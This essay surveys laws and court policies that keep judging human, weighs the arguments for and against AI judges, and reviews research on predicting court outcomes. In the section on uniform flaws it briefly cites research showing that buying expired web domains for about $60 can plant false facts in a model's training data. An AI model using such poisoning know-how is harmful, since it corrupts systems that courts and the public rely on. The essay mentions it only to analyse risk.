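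Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees nearly all of the country's courts, adopted Resolution 615 in March 2025. Judges may use AI, including language models, to assist them, but it may not decide cases autonomously, and judges remain fully responsible for their rulings. The resolution bans systems that assess someone's personality or behaviour to predict crime or reoffending as grounds for a ruling, and systems that rank people by social situation to judge how plausible their claims or testimony are. A Brazilian judge could therefore use AI to draft the reasons for refusing bail, but could not base those reasons on a COMPAS score.

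Colombia's rule comes from a case in which a mother asked the courts to make a health insurer cover her autistic son's treatment without charging fees. An appeal judge in Cartagena ruled for the boy in January 2023 and included answers from ChatGPT in the judgment. The Constitutional Court reviewed the case in ruling T-323 of 2024 and found no breach of due process, because the judge had reached and justified a decision before consulting the chatbot. It also held that AI may not replace a judge's own reasoning, that judges must be open about using it and check what it produces, and that the body governing Colombia's courts should issue guidelines. The due process finding depends on the order of events, which outsiders can rarely verify because a judge who asked ChatGPT first and wrote the reasons afterwards could produce the same judgment.

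China's Supreme People's Court published an opinion in December 2022 that encourages courts to use AI widely but bars it from deciding cases in place of a judge, however far the technology advances. AI output may serve only as a reference, and litigants and other users may decline AI assistance or stop using it at any point. The opinion is a policy document for courts, not a statute, so a litigant may find it hard to enforce. Xixin Wang points out in *Case 1* that China's data protection law separately lets people refuse decisions made entirely by automation when these significantly affect them.

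In July 2025, the Kerala High Court issued one of the strictest policies, which bars judges and staff in the state's trial courts from using AI to arrive at any finding, relief, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, but a person must check the results, and anyone who breaks the policy risks disciplinary action. By banning any use of AI to reach a decision, the policy avoids the question of how much influence is too much. The ban is hard to enforce, because a judge can ask a chatbot for an opinion on a private phone and leave no trace in the judgment.

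### The United States

No general statute in the United States forbids courts to let software decide cases. The main limit is the constitutional guarantee of due process, which binds both federal and state governments. Before a government takes someone's liberty or property, it generally has to give notice and a chance to be heard by a neutral decision-maker. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts determine how elaborate the hearing must be by weighing the person's interest, the risk of a wrong decision and how far more procedure would reduce it, and the burden on the government. A cheap and accurate program for deciding small debt cases might do fairly well on this test.

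An algorithm would face greater legal obstacles as a judge in criminal cases, where defendants have a right to a jury for serious charges. But the Supreme Court has been flexible about who may carry out lesser judicial tasks. In *Shadwick v. City of Tampa* (1972), it let court clerks without legal training issue arrest warrants for breaches of city ordinances, because they were neutral and able to judge whether there was probable cause. The case did not address whether the officer had to be human.

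Most states have adopted some version of the American Bar Association's Model Code of Judicial Conduct, which requires judges to hear and decide the cases assigned to them. A judge who let a chatbot decide a case would breach this duty and could face discipline, but the ruling would not automatically be void.

In July 2025 the administrative office of the federal courts circulated interim guidance that cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It encourages each court to write its own policy. California's Judicial Council adopted a binding rule requiring every court that allows generative AI to have a policy by mid-December 2025. The rule covers court staff and the work that judges do outside their cases. For judges' work on the cases themselves, the council adopted only an advisory standard, because judges are supposed to be independent even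 of the bodies that run their courts.

Virginia has a statute, but it covers only criminal justice. Since July 2025, it has required the judge or other responsible official to make every decision on matters such as pretrial detention, guilt, sentencing and parole, and has barred any such decision without human involvement. Officials may still use an AI tool's recommendation, which the defendant can challenge as far as other law allows. The requirement of human involvement is easy to meet, and Kentucky's pretrial officers, who compare a score with a list of criteria, would probably satisfy it.

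### What each rule bars

| Rule | Automated effect | Reliance on a profile | Use in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Barred, with exceptions for law, contract and consent | Allowed if a person decides | Allowed |
| Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | Barred if adverse or significant, unless a law authorises it with safeguards | Allowed if a person decides and the profiling does not discriminate on sensitive grounds | Allowed |
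| AI Act | No express ban; Recital 61 opposes it | Mostly allowed, with duties for high-risk tools from December 2027 | Allowed, with the same duties |
| France, Article 47 | Barred, with exceptions | Barred as a basis for rulings that assess conduct | Otherwise allowed |
| Italy, Law 132 | Barred | No specific rule | Allowed, but the magistrate must decide each question |
| Brazil, Resolution 615 | Barred | Barred for predicting crime or reoffending | Allowed as an aid |
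| Colombia, T-323 | Barred | No specific rule | Allowed as support, if disclosed and checked |
| China, 2022 opinion | Barred | No specific rule | Allowed as a reference |
| Kerala, 2025 policy | Barred | Barred if the profile comes from AI | Barred for findings, relief, orders and judgments |
| Virginia, 2025 statute | Barred in criminal justice | Allowed, open to challenge | Allowed |

The rules are also enforced differently. A litigant in France can ask a higher court to overturn a ruling that breaches Article 47, while in Kerala a breach of the policy mainly exposes the judge to discipline.

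### Discretion and Estonia's logging permits

In a case about an agency rather than a court, the Estonian Supreme Court set a limit on automated decisions that depends on how much the law leaves to judgment. Estonia's Environmental Board used a rule-based expert system to handle notices from landowners who wanted to fell trees. The board issued tens of thousands of permits a year, some within seconds of receiving the notice, according to Ivo Pilving, a judge of the court, in *Requirements for electronic procedures in the recent case law*.

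In May 2021 Estonia's Environmental Board permitted felling on 8.5 hectares near the village of Päraküla, more than half of it clear-cutting. The land was home to 20 endangered bird species and belonged to the core of the country's "green network", a planning category meant to protect connected natural areas. A local association sued, and two lower courts rejected its claims. The Supreme Court ruled for the association on 28 September 2023, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Päraküla selts MTÜ vs. Environmental Board*.

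The law required the Board to check that felling would not damage the green network. The municipality had set no specific conditions for this check, so the Board had broad discretion. But nobody had programmed the software to consider the question, so the Board never exercised that discretion. The court held that an authority is responsible for the lawfulness of its automated decisions and for the accuracy of the data behind them. ERR News reported in *Estonia's top court* that a human must take part if the technology cannot meet the legal requirements. According to Pilving's summary of the result, an authority may automate standard discretionary decisions, but a human official must make complex or atypical ones.

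In two cases before the Tallinn Administrative Court in December 2022, some opponents of logging claimed that AI had issued the logging permits and that the law forbids this wherever there is any room for discretion. According to Katrin Nyman-Metcalf's *Case 1*, the court found that the forestry authority had used electronic tools, not AI, and that these had left its staff free to exercise discretion. The Supreme Court later accepted that software may handle some discretionary decisions, provided that it takes into account everything the law requires.

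Under the Estonian test, courts could probably automate payment orders, where the court weighs nothing, but could not use a robot judge for disputed small claims. The test's practical weakness is that somebody has to notice that a case is atypical before a human can decide it. At Päraküla, the software treated the land like any other forest. A bail program with no field for surgery would make the same mistake with Daniel, because it would lack the information that makes his case unusual.

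### How much depends on "solely"

Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive apply only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The AI Act contains a similarly limited ban, which has applied since February 2025. It prohibits AI that relies solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime, but allows software that supports a human assessment already based on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

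In each case, adding a person can make a prohibited practice lawful without any change to the software or its output. If a judge reads Daniel's hospital letter and still follows the program's recommendation to detain him, the decision is no longer solely automated. Detention orders that a judge signs without reading are harder to classify, because a government could cite her signature as evidence of human involvement. Courts and regulators have had to work out how much the judge must do before a decision no longer counts as "solely" automated.

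In 1978, French legislators provided that no administrative or private decision assessing someone's behaviour could have a computer profile as its *sole* basis. They left the word "sole" out of the rule for courts. If Daniel's score counts as an evaluation of his personality, his lawyer could challenge the detention order in France by showing that the judge had based it on the score. Under the directive, the lawyer would have to show that no person had really made the decision, which is much harder to prove when a judge has signed the order.

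## Arguments for and against keeping judgment human

Judges, or the bodies that run their courts, wrote many of the rules that reserve judging for humans, including those in Kerala, China and Colombia. They had an obvious interest in the outcome, because such rules determine whether a machine may take over judges' work.

Governments also have an interest in keeping judgment human, because politicians can attack the judges when a court blocks a popular policy. Gentile (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Crises of Judicial Power*, recalls a British headline that called judges "Enemies of the people" and an Italian newspaper that called judges in Florence "anti-Italian" after they stopped the deportation of some asylum seekers to Tunisia. If those rulings had come from software that a ministry had bought and configured, critics would presumably have blamed the minister.

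Such interests may explain why judging has stayed human, but they don't justify it, because they would exist even if machines judged better than people. They don't discredit the rule that people must judge either, just as patients have good reason to want rules on who may operate even though surgeons help write them. A justification has to hold for someone with no job or election at stake, such as Daniel in his cell or Ms Weber with her cracked bicycle.

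### The case for machine judges

The American law professor Eugene Volokh made the best-known case for machine judges in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). He proposed assessing a judge by the opinions it writes. He argued that if a program could regularly beat human judges in opinion-writing competitions and were safe from hackers, society should in principle accept it as a judge, even though its opinions involve no human judgment.

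1. Society should accept a new kind of judge whose rulings are at least as good as those of the judges it has.
2. The best test of a ruling is whether the written opinion persuades expert readers who don't know who wrote it.
3. Software can pass that test.
4. Therefore, society should accept such software as a judge.

The third premise was speculative in 2019 and now looks fairly safe. In a Stanford study by Salinas et al. (2026), sixteen law professors answered 40 questions about contract law. They then compared pairs of answers, without knowing which came from a colleague and which from a language model, and chose the one they would rather give to a student. They chose the model's answer in 75% of nearly 3,000 comparisons, according to Toohey (2026), in *AI beat law professors in 75% of blind matchups, Stanford finds*. Answering a student's question is easier than deciding between two people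 who tell different stories, but it would be risky to base the case for human judges on the claim that models write bad opinions.

The second premise is more doubtful, since a persuasive opinion can be wrong. Volokh replies that nobody has an answer key for hard legal questions, and that lawyers already rate judges by how convincing their opinions are. His argument works better for questions of law than for questions of fact. An opinion could argue well for sending Daniel to jail without mentioning the hospital letter, and a panel that read only the opinion would not notice the omission.

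Volokh's first premise is that AI judges should be compared with the judges a country actually has. The question, in a line quoted in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2021), is only whether AI judges "are at least as fair as human judges". Human judges are not very consistent. Bessis, Wills and colleagues note that even the order in which judges see the evidence can affect how they assess a criminal case. Software may have similar faults, but auditors can test for them. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan points out that nobody can reliably test a human judge for racial bias by changing only the defendant's race and asking for a second ruling. Anyone with access to a program can run this test on it in minutes.

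A program can be consistent without being neutral, because it may treat everyone in the same bad way. Coan and Surden (2025) trace the appeal of seemingly neutral AI analysis to lawyers' hope, dating back at least to Jeremy Bentham, of removing human subjectivity from judging. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, reject the idea that language models fulfil this hope.

For many people, though, the alternative to a machine is no hearing. Ms Weber might easily decide that €900 is not worth a lawsuit. *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It* (2025) presents automated arbitration as predictable, efficient and "very cheap". The legal writer David Lat was about to contest a traffic ticket in court, months after receiving it, and would gladly have taken an immediate ruling from a "judge-bot" instead. He suggests in *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can’t Replace Them (Yet)* that courts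 try this in minor cases if all parties consent.

English courts already use software to decide one narrow point. When the defendant in an online money claim admits the debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a judge reconsiders them only on request, as Meliniotis (2026) explains in *The Algorithm and the Tribunal*. Both sides agree that the defendant owes the money, but if the creditor wanted it sooner, the algorithm has decided a small dispute about when it must be paid. Strictly, this is an exception to the claim that no court lets software alone decide a contested case.

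The argument from access supports offering software to people who would otherwise have no access to a court, but not replacing a judge who is available. It also depends on governments adding the cheap tribunal to the existing courts, and a finance ministry might prefer to replace the courts with it.

### Reasons

Courts have to explain their rulings, and one argument for human judges starts from this duty.

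1. A court may bind the losing party only if the ruling rests on the reasons the court gives for it.
2. The reasons that a machine states may not be what produced its output.
3. Therefore, a court may not bind the losing party by a machine's ruling.

Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026) summarises the Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira's argument that giving reasons is part of what makes an act judicial. In his view, a court's authority depends on a case-specific justification that a human judge has written and can defend, whereas pattern-matching systems offer only correlations, however accurate they are on average.

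The second premise is plausible. Law professor Eric Posner says language models "produce plausible legal arguments", but it isn't clear that these reasons motivate their decisions (*How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, University of Chicago Law School, on his April 2026 lecture). A model writes both its ruling and its reasons one word at a time, so reasons written after the ruling can't have produced it. Even when the reasons come first, a detail in the case file that they don't mention, such as a surname, may have changed the result.

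However, human judges often fail the standard in the first premise. In the Italian sexual violence trial, for example, the written reasons differed from what the judges had discussed. Posner calls the gap between how judges decide and how they publicly justify their decisions the "paradox of the official story". If a ruling were binding only when its stated reasons had caused it, many human rulings would not be binding.

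A defender of human judgment can fall back on a weaker premise, that the judge must be willing to change the result if the reasons do not support it. Judges sometimes change a result when an opinion "won't write", meaning that they cannot justify the result on paper. But a court could build the same step into software by having it draft reasons, check them against the file and start again if they fail. A higher court could also overturn a ruling because its reasons were bad, whether a person or software wrote them.

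Machines may even have an advantage here. An auditor can change one fact, run the case again and see whether the result changes, which shows more about what caused a decision than any written opinion can. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his co-authors, quoted by Chen and colleagues, expect algorithms to make the motivations behind decisions far more visible than they are in people. This helps a defendant only if his lawyer is allowed to run the program.

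The argument from reasons is therefore a good one against deciding cases by a bare score, or by any output that nobody can check and contest, but it doesn't show that a human has to write the reasons. De Oliveira's demand for a person who can defend the reasons is a demand for someone to take responsibility, and it needs a separate argument.

### Hearing

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that adjudication differs from other ways of settling disputes because the parties take part by presenting evidence and arguments to whoever decides. A vote or a coin toss can also settle a dispute, but neither requires anyone to hear the parties first.

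1. Before a court rules against people, it owes them a hearing by someone who can understand them.
2. Software can process what people say but cannot understand it.
3. Therefore, a hearing before software is not the hearing that a court owes them.

Chen and colleagues tested whether ordinary people share this view. In September 2020 they had 1,710 American adults read a story about a 25-year-old called John Smith, who loses in every version. In one, he wants a refund for a $2,500 camera with a smudged lens, and the case goes to arbitration. In another, he asks for bail after police find four pounds of marijuana in his car. In the third, he has robbed a bank, the teller has died of a heart attack, and he asks for a lighter sentence for manslaughter.

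The researchers also randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace or was too complex to describe in simple terms. The story described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent. Participants then rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story.

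| Change to the story | Effect on fairness rating, 2020 | Effect on fairness rating, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| An algorithm decides instead of a human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| John has a hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| The decision is easy to retrace | +0.305 | +0.295 |

People rated the algorithm as less fair than a human judge. A hearing improved the ratings of both, and the researchers found no significant difference in the size of the improvement. In the second experiment, the gains from a hearing and a retraceable decision together almost exactly offset the algorithm's lower rating, so an algorithm with both features was rated about as fair as a human judge with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

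That comparison favors the algorithm. When both gave John a hearing, the human judge still scored about 0.65 points higher. A government that can afford to improve the procedure for an algorithm may also be able to improve it for a judge, although hearings before a person cost more.

Chen and colleagues also asked why people preferred the human. They estimated that beliefs about whether John had a voice explained only 2% of the gap, and beliefs about whether the judge understood him 12%. Beliefs about thoroughness and accuracy explained 27% and 29%. If these estimates are right, most of the gap could shrink as people come to see machines as accurate. The estimates assume that nothing unmeasured influenced both these beliefs and the fairness ratings, which the researchers call a strong assumption and cannot verify.

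The gap in perceived fairness between human and algorithmic decisions was about the same in all three stories, even though the stakes ranged from a camera to ten years in prison. The kind of proceeding mattered more. Participants rated the sentencing over a point fairer than the arbitration, whether a human or an algorithm decided. Private arbitration, which they rated the least fair of the three, may be where algorithms first decide real disputes.

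The experiments are limited evidence of what courts owe people. Participants read about a stranger's case and had nothing at stake. They took part before ChatGPT existed, and in the stories they read, John spoke to a computer that transcribed his words for the algorithm. Chen and colleagues also warn that a government could use sham hearings and false explanations to make a procedure seem fairer than it is, in which case people could be satisfied without having had a real hearing.

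Defenders of machine judges can challenge the second premise by arguing that what matters is whether what people say can change the result, not what the listener experiences, if anything. Language models meet that standard. Researchers at Maynooth University and University College Dublin found that the quality of legal argument swayed every major model they tested, according to Scottish Legal News' *Study: AI judges risk being too persuadable*.

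This finding supports machine judges less than it first seems to. Good arguments should sway a judge, but a judge must also notice when the better-argued side has the worse case. If models are "very persuadable", as The Irish Times' *Research raises concerns about impact on justice systems of using AI* (2026) puts it, a machine court could favour whoever can pay for the best brief. Human judges have the same weakness to some degree, and cheap AI might even narrow the gap between rich and poor litigants by writing good briefs for both.

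The remaining part of the argument is about respect. Another philosopher, Jeremy Waldron, writes that law treats people as having their own view of how a rule applies to them. Daniel may want to explain his surgery to someone who knows what it is to be ill and afraid of losing a job, even if a program would give his letter the same weight. This interest is real, and it is probably stronger when a court can take away someone's liberty or children than when it orders a refund. But it supports a right to ask for a human hearing more clearly than it supports forcing one on Lat, who would rather have a quick answer about his traffic ticket.

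### Responsibility

Rulings differ from advice because the state will use force to carry them out. If a bailiff takes Ms Weber's property or a guard locks Daniel's door, someone should have to answer for it.

1. The state may enforce a ruling only if someone can answer for it as their own judgment.
2. Software cannot answer for anything.
3. When software alone decides, no person has made the judgment, so nobody else can answer for it in this way either.
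4. Therefore, the state may not enforce a ruling that software alone has made.

Meliniotis, who works in dispute resolution, develops this argument for construction disputes in England. He expects technical problems such as invented case law to be temporary, and wants an objection that would still hold if a machine were more accurate than most arbitrators. He argues that a ruling should be enforceable only if it has a responsible human author and courts can supervise the process rather than merely ratify its output. He doesn't require judges to be wise, or even to give reasons, because English law already lets parties agree to an award without reasons.

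To test this, Meliniotis imagines a building contract that sends every dispute to "ChatGPT", his shorthand for any fully autonomous system. The system reads both sides' documents and orders one company to pay a large sum. The company refuses, and the winner asks a court to enforce the order. Meliniotis found no reported case on the question, so he considers three arguments the winner might make.

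| The winner's argument | Why it is attractive | Why Meliniotis thinks it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The output is an arbitrator's award or an adjudicator's decision | Courts enforce these readily | The Arbitration Act 1996 treats an arbitrator's authority as personal, and judges have said the same of adjudicators |
| The output is an expert's determination | Courts allow few challenges, and the expert can be a firm | Courts defer to the skill and accountability of people, even inside a firm |
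| The parties simply agreed to accept the output | Contracts often tie a payment to an outside figure, such as the Bank of England's base rate | The base rate is a fact, whereas the system chooses between rival claims |

The third argument is the winner's best. Meliniotis replies that parties may agree on a figure to use in their contract, but may not require a court to enforce an unreviewable decision about who is right. He would enforce a settlement that the two companies signed after seeing the system's output, because people would then have accepted a known result. He objects only to promising in advance to accept whatever result the system produces.

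His distinction is sensible but may matter less than he thinks. If the companies had agreed to settle a disputed invoice by tossing a coin, the coin would be no more responsible for the outcome than the software is, and it isn't obvious that a court should protect two willing businesses from their own agreement. The argument from responsibility is stronger in public courts, where the defendant hasn't agreed to how the case will be decided.

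The usual objection to the third premise is that a person or institution can answer for a system without deciding each case. The Estonian Supreme Court held the Environmental Board responsible for its automated logging permits, and a ministry could answer for a machine court in the same way. Human judges also answer for little, because litigants usually can't sue them. In the United States, this protection covers even a judge accused of outsourcing a whole ruling to AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *Judge allegedly outsourced entire ruling to AI and still can't be sued*.

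Meliniotis replies that paying damages is different from being responsible. The law protects judges from lawsuits so that they can decide independently, but a judge still signs her rulings and has to disclose conflicts of interest. Colleagues and newspapers can criticise her by name, and she can do better next time. A ministry can answer for how well a system works overall, but nobody there can explain Daniel's detention as their own judgment.

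This is partly symbolic, as Meliniotis accepts, but also practical. A judge who may have to defend a particular ruling has a motive to look at that file, while an official who answers for 100,000 rulings has a motive to get the average right, which the system can do even if it fails the few people with unusual cases. This seems to be the best of the four arguments for a human judge, because it applies however accurate the software becomes.

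It also requires judges to do more than sign rulings. A judge who hasn't read the file can't answer for the ruling in a way that would help Daniel. Meliniotis therefore considers mixed decision-making a greater threat than full automation. He would not let software summarise the parties' cases, identify the issues or weigh the evidence, because a judge who relies on it for these tasks gradually becomes the ruling's publisher rather than its author. Few laws go that far, though Kerala's policy comes close.

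### Competence

Aristotle used *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, to mean the ability to see what a particular situation requires when general rules don't settle it. Lawyers who doubt that machines can judge often have something like this ability in mind.

1. Some cases need a judge who can see that a rule, applied as written, would miss what matters.
2. Software can only apply rules and repeat patterns.
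3. Therefore, software will judge some cases badly.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran tested how a language model decides when law and sympathy conflict. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case file had four versions, which varied in whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, while sympathy did not. The defendant's good or bad qualities had influenced the human judges, at least at the margins.

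A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, compared the newer GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on a case in which a driver gives a friend a lift, the friend is hurt in a crash, and the court must decide which state's law applies. According to Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, the researchers varied where the accident happened, how sympathetic the parties were, and whether the governing law was a firm rule or a flexible standard. GPT-5 got the law right every time, while the judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong.

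The researchers scored every departure from the law as an error. That may be too strict under a flexible standard, where a judge who reaches a different result may be using discretion that the law deliberately gives her. But the judges also made errors under the firm rule, which left them much less discretion.

These results undermine the usual form of the competence argument, that machines are too crude to handle law, because the models handled it more accurately than experienced judges. Posner doubts that following the law more strictly makes for better judging, since law students also apply the law rigidly. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in his lecture. A Washington Post column quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* suggested that the judges' openness to influence shows either fallibility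 or superior wisdom, and that the two might be the same thing.

In the war crimes case, fallibility seems the better description. Two defendants who did the same thing should not get different rulings on a point of law because one is more likeable. The less likeable defendant would have a fair complaint but could never prove it, because no judge would write down the real reason.

But the experiment can't show how a model would handle Daniel's case. Posner and Saran varied a feature that was supposed to be irrelevant, so ignoring it was correct. Daniel's surgery is highly relevant to whether he will come back to court, even if no rule mentions hospitals. Practical wisdom consists largely in telling these two kinds of circumstance apart. A judge who ignored both would decide Daniel's case badly despite passing the war crimes test.

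Strictness can also do harm when legislators didn't expect it. They often write broad rules assuming that police, prosecutors and judges will use common sense, so a court that applied every such rule to the letter would be harsher than legislators intended. But leniency that depends on a judge's sympathy reaches only some people. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) describes a tension that judges often face between following rules and considering the circumstances. Human judges have not resolved it either.

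Software probably doesn't have to be strict, either. Courts often ask what a "reasonable person" would have done, a question with no fixed rule to apply. The law professor Christopher Buccafusco and two computer scientists at Duke University compared chatbots' answers to such questions with people's. The chatbots came close to human judgments in some areas and showed worrying tendencies in others, according to Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What's "Reasonable"?* (2026). A developer could presumably also train a model to be more lenient, but someone would then have to decide how lenient it should be for all defendants at once.

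Some specialists still consider the technology inadequate. Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein (2026), in *Generative Misinterpretation*, argue that language models are "not yet fit for use in judicial chambers", even for interpreting a contract or statute. This objection may no longer hold if the models improve. A more lasting objection is that a model trained on judgments depends on people continuing to judge, but this concerns the source of the model's competence rather than its level.

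Posner himself wants humans to decide close cases, for reasons of responsibility rather than competence. In such a case, he said, a human should "flip the coin so we can argue about it". If a case really could go either way, skill can't settle it, and people want someone to argue with.

### One flaw in every case

The four arguments so far compare one judge with one machine. A country has thousands of judges, however, and might have a single program.

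1. Different judges make different mistakes, so their rulings conflict and their mistakes come to light.
2. A program that every court uses makes the same mistake in every similar case.
3. A mistake that every court makes is harder to notice, and the same people suffer from it each time.
4. Therefore, a program could make fewer mistakes than the average judge and still make the courts worse.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 bail cases, human judges wrongly detain 100 people, more or less at random. A program wrongly detains only 50, but all of them once missed a court date because of illness. A person wrongly detained by one judge has a decent chance with a second judge on appeal, but the people the program wrongly detains would lose before it every time, including on appeal if the higher court used it too.

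Something similar has already happened with much simpler software. The faulty formula in Form E gave wrong totals in thousands of English divorces. A tired clerk would have made some of those mistakes, but would not have repeated the same one so many times.

Meliniotis argues that human bias is "personal and variegated" and spread over many judges, whom the parties can challenge one by one, whereas a program's bias comes from its training and its developer's choices and repeats wherever the program is used. A program used in many courts would also be a more valuable target for attackers than a single judge. A speaker on a panel described in Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* cited research by Google scientists in which spending as little as $60 on expired web domains could plant a false fact in a model's training data. Volokh had made security against such attacks a condition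 of accepting machine judges.

The same uniformity can also be an advantage. Once engineers find a flaw, they can correct it in every court overnight, while retraining thousands of judges takes years and may not work. Mullainathan has argued that this makes biased algorithms easier to fix than biased people.

This reply holds only if someone finds the flaw. Auditors can search for the problems they think of, such as different treatment by race, but few would think to test for surgery. Conflicting rulings expose problems that nobody was looking for, but those conflicts disappear if every court relies on the same program. A court system could keep some of that protection without a human judge in every case by using several independently built programs, or by sending a random sample of cases to human judges who don't see the program's answer.

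## Why forecasting a decision is not the same as making it

Many of the programs that prompt talk of robot judges were built to match the decisions of human judges, rather than to decide cases well. A match therefore counts as a success even when the judge got the law wrong.

To build such a forecaster, researchers collect past cases with known outcomes. They enter each case either as set fields, such as the type of dispute and the court it came from, or as text. They put some of the cases aside and train a model on the rest. A simple text model gives a weight to each of several thousand phrases, positive if the phrase tends to occur in cases that claimants won and negative if in cases they lost. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit the known outcomes as closely as possible. For a new case, the model adds up the weights of the phrases it finds and predicts a win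 if the total is above zero. To test the model, the researchers run it on the cases they put aside and count the correct predictions.

The phrases used in this procedure need not have any legal importance. Some forecasters do work from legally relevant factors, as HYPO did. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) reports that later programs of that kind reached accuracies of up to 92% on American trade secret cases. But describing cases by such factors takes a lot of expert work, and most researchers now start from text.

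### Forecasts made after the ruling

Medvedeva, Wieling and Vols (2022), in *Rethinking the field of automatic prediction of court decisions*, separate three tasks that researchers had been calling prediction. In outcome identification, a program finds the verdict in a judgment that states it. In outcome-based categorisation, it sorts judgments by who won, using text the court wrote after deciding, excluding the verdict. Outcome forecasting uses only material that existed before the court ruled.

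Few researchers have produced the forecasts that someone waiting for a ruling needs. In *Legal Judgment Prediction*, Medvedeva and McBride (2023) reviewed 171 papers that claimed to predict court decisions and found only 12 that used suitable data. Those 12 reported accuracies between 56% and 79%. Papers that took their input from the judgments themselves often reported more than 90%, and one reported 99% for French courts.

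The study that made the field famous categorised existing judgments. In 2016 Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues reported that their program predicted rulings of the European Court of Human Rights with 79% accuracy, on a sample where random guessing would have scored 50%. The program's input came from the Court's own judgments. Medvedeva, Üstun and colleagues pointed out in *Automatic Judgement Forecasting for Pending Applications* (2021) that this input even included some of the Court's arguments that referred to the outcome. A later experiment that corrected this error averaged 75% accuracy.

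Frank Pasquale and Glyn Cashwell criticised the Aletras study more fundamentally in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviourism* (2018). A judge writing up the facts already knows who will win, and selects and words the facts accordingly. A program trained on that text may learn how judges justify their rulings rather than what leads to them.

Daniel Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman avoided this problem in their 2017 model of the US Supreme Court by using a database of details recorded by experts, such as the kind of case, its date and the lower court it came from, rather than the text of judgments. The model correctly predicted 70.2% of outcomes and 71.9% of individual votes over nearly two centuries of cases, according to the abstract quoted by Best Practice AI, a site that collects examples of AI use.

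Those figures should be compared with a baseline. The party that brings a case to the Supreme Court has historically won at least 66% of the time, according to Legalytics, a newsletter on court statistics, so anyone can do fairly well by always predicting that this party will win. On cases from the past century, Katz and his co-authors beat their own simple comparison model by nearly 5%. They showed that the Court's behaviour has some regularity, but their data did not record who had the better legal argument.

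Medvedeva and colleagues measured how much hindsight helps prediction by testing models on the same cases twice. When the European Court of Human Rights asks a government to answer a complaint, it often publishes a summary of the applicant's account, generally years before it rules. The researchers trained some models on these summaries and others on the facts sections of the eventual judgments. The table gives the accuracy of the best model of each kind, next to the score for predicting a violation in every case.

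| Year of ruling | Facts taken from the judgment | Summary from before the judgment | Always "violation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87% | 68% | 60% |
| 2019 | 92% | 67% | 58% |
| 2020 | 62% | 65% | 67% |

For 2019, forecasts made from the earlier documents scored 25 points lower, and the best forecaster was only nine points ahead of a very simple rule. Hindsight may not explain the whole drop, because the early summaries give only the applicant's side and so lack facts that the judges later considered.

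In 2020 every model did worse than the rule of always predicting "violation", and Medvedeva and colleagues could not explain why. The comparison is a little harsh, because they had trained the models on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so the training data did not show that violations were more common. Still, a lawyer who had relied on the 2019 results would have had no warning that the models would do so poorly in 2020.

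Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction*, looked for words that reveal the outcome in short summaries of British employment tribunal cases. A language model had written the summaries under instructions to leave the outcome out. Legal experts still found hints of it in about a quarter of the 1,128 test claims. For example, the phrase "claimant failed to" suggests that the claimant lost.

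The researchers scored the models on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives higher scores for finding each kind of outcome without predicting it too often. A model that used 5,000 phrases scored 0.62. Law PhD students who specialised in employment law and read the same summaries scored about 0.51. A model restricted to 200 suspect phrases scored 0.56, higher than the students, even though it had almost no information about the dispute.

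When Watson and colleagues removed those 200 phrases and trained the model again, it still scored almost 0.62. They conclude that judgments remain usable if researchers clean them first. This may be too optimistic. Software picked the suspect phrases, and a law professor who checked a small sample agreed with it only 53% of the time, so some hints probably survived the cleaning. The comparison with people is also less settled than it looks. Steffek (2026) reports in *AI-based Court Outcome Prediction* that human experts did better than the models on plain wins and losses in an earlier experiment on the same tribunal.

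### Language models that may know the answer

A language model can have another kind of hindsight, because the ruling may have been in its training data. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes a test in which researchers told a model to forecast an American appeal using only what was known two weeks before the ruling. The model correctly gave the appeal no chance, but all five of its supporting claims described the ruling itself. A version that had to check the dates of its evidence put the chance of success at 15%.

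Such memories can also be wrong. In a disability benefits case in *TEMPO* (2026), a model with a cut-off in early June 2018 cited a ruling from late June and another from August, both against the claimant. The claimant won, so at least some of what the model recalled seems to have been false.

The safest way to test forecasts is to record them while cases are pending and then wait for the decisions, as Medvedeva and McBride recommend. The Economist set up a public contest of this kind for the Supreme Court term that began in October 2025, where people could compete against language models (Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge*).

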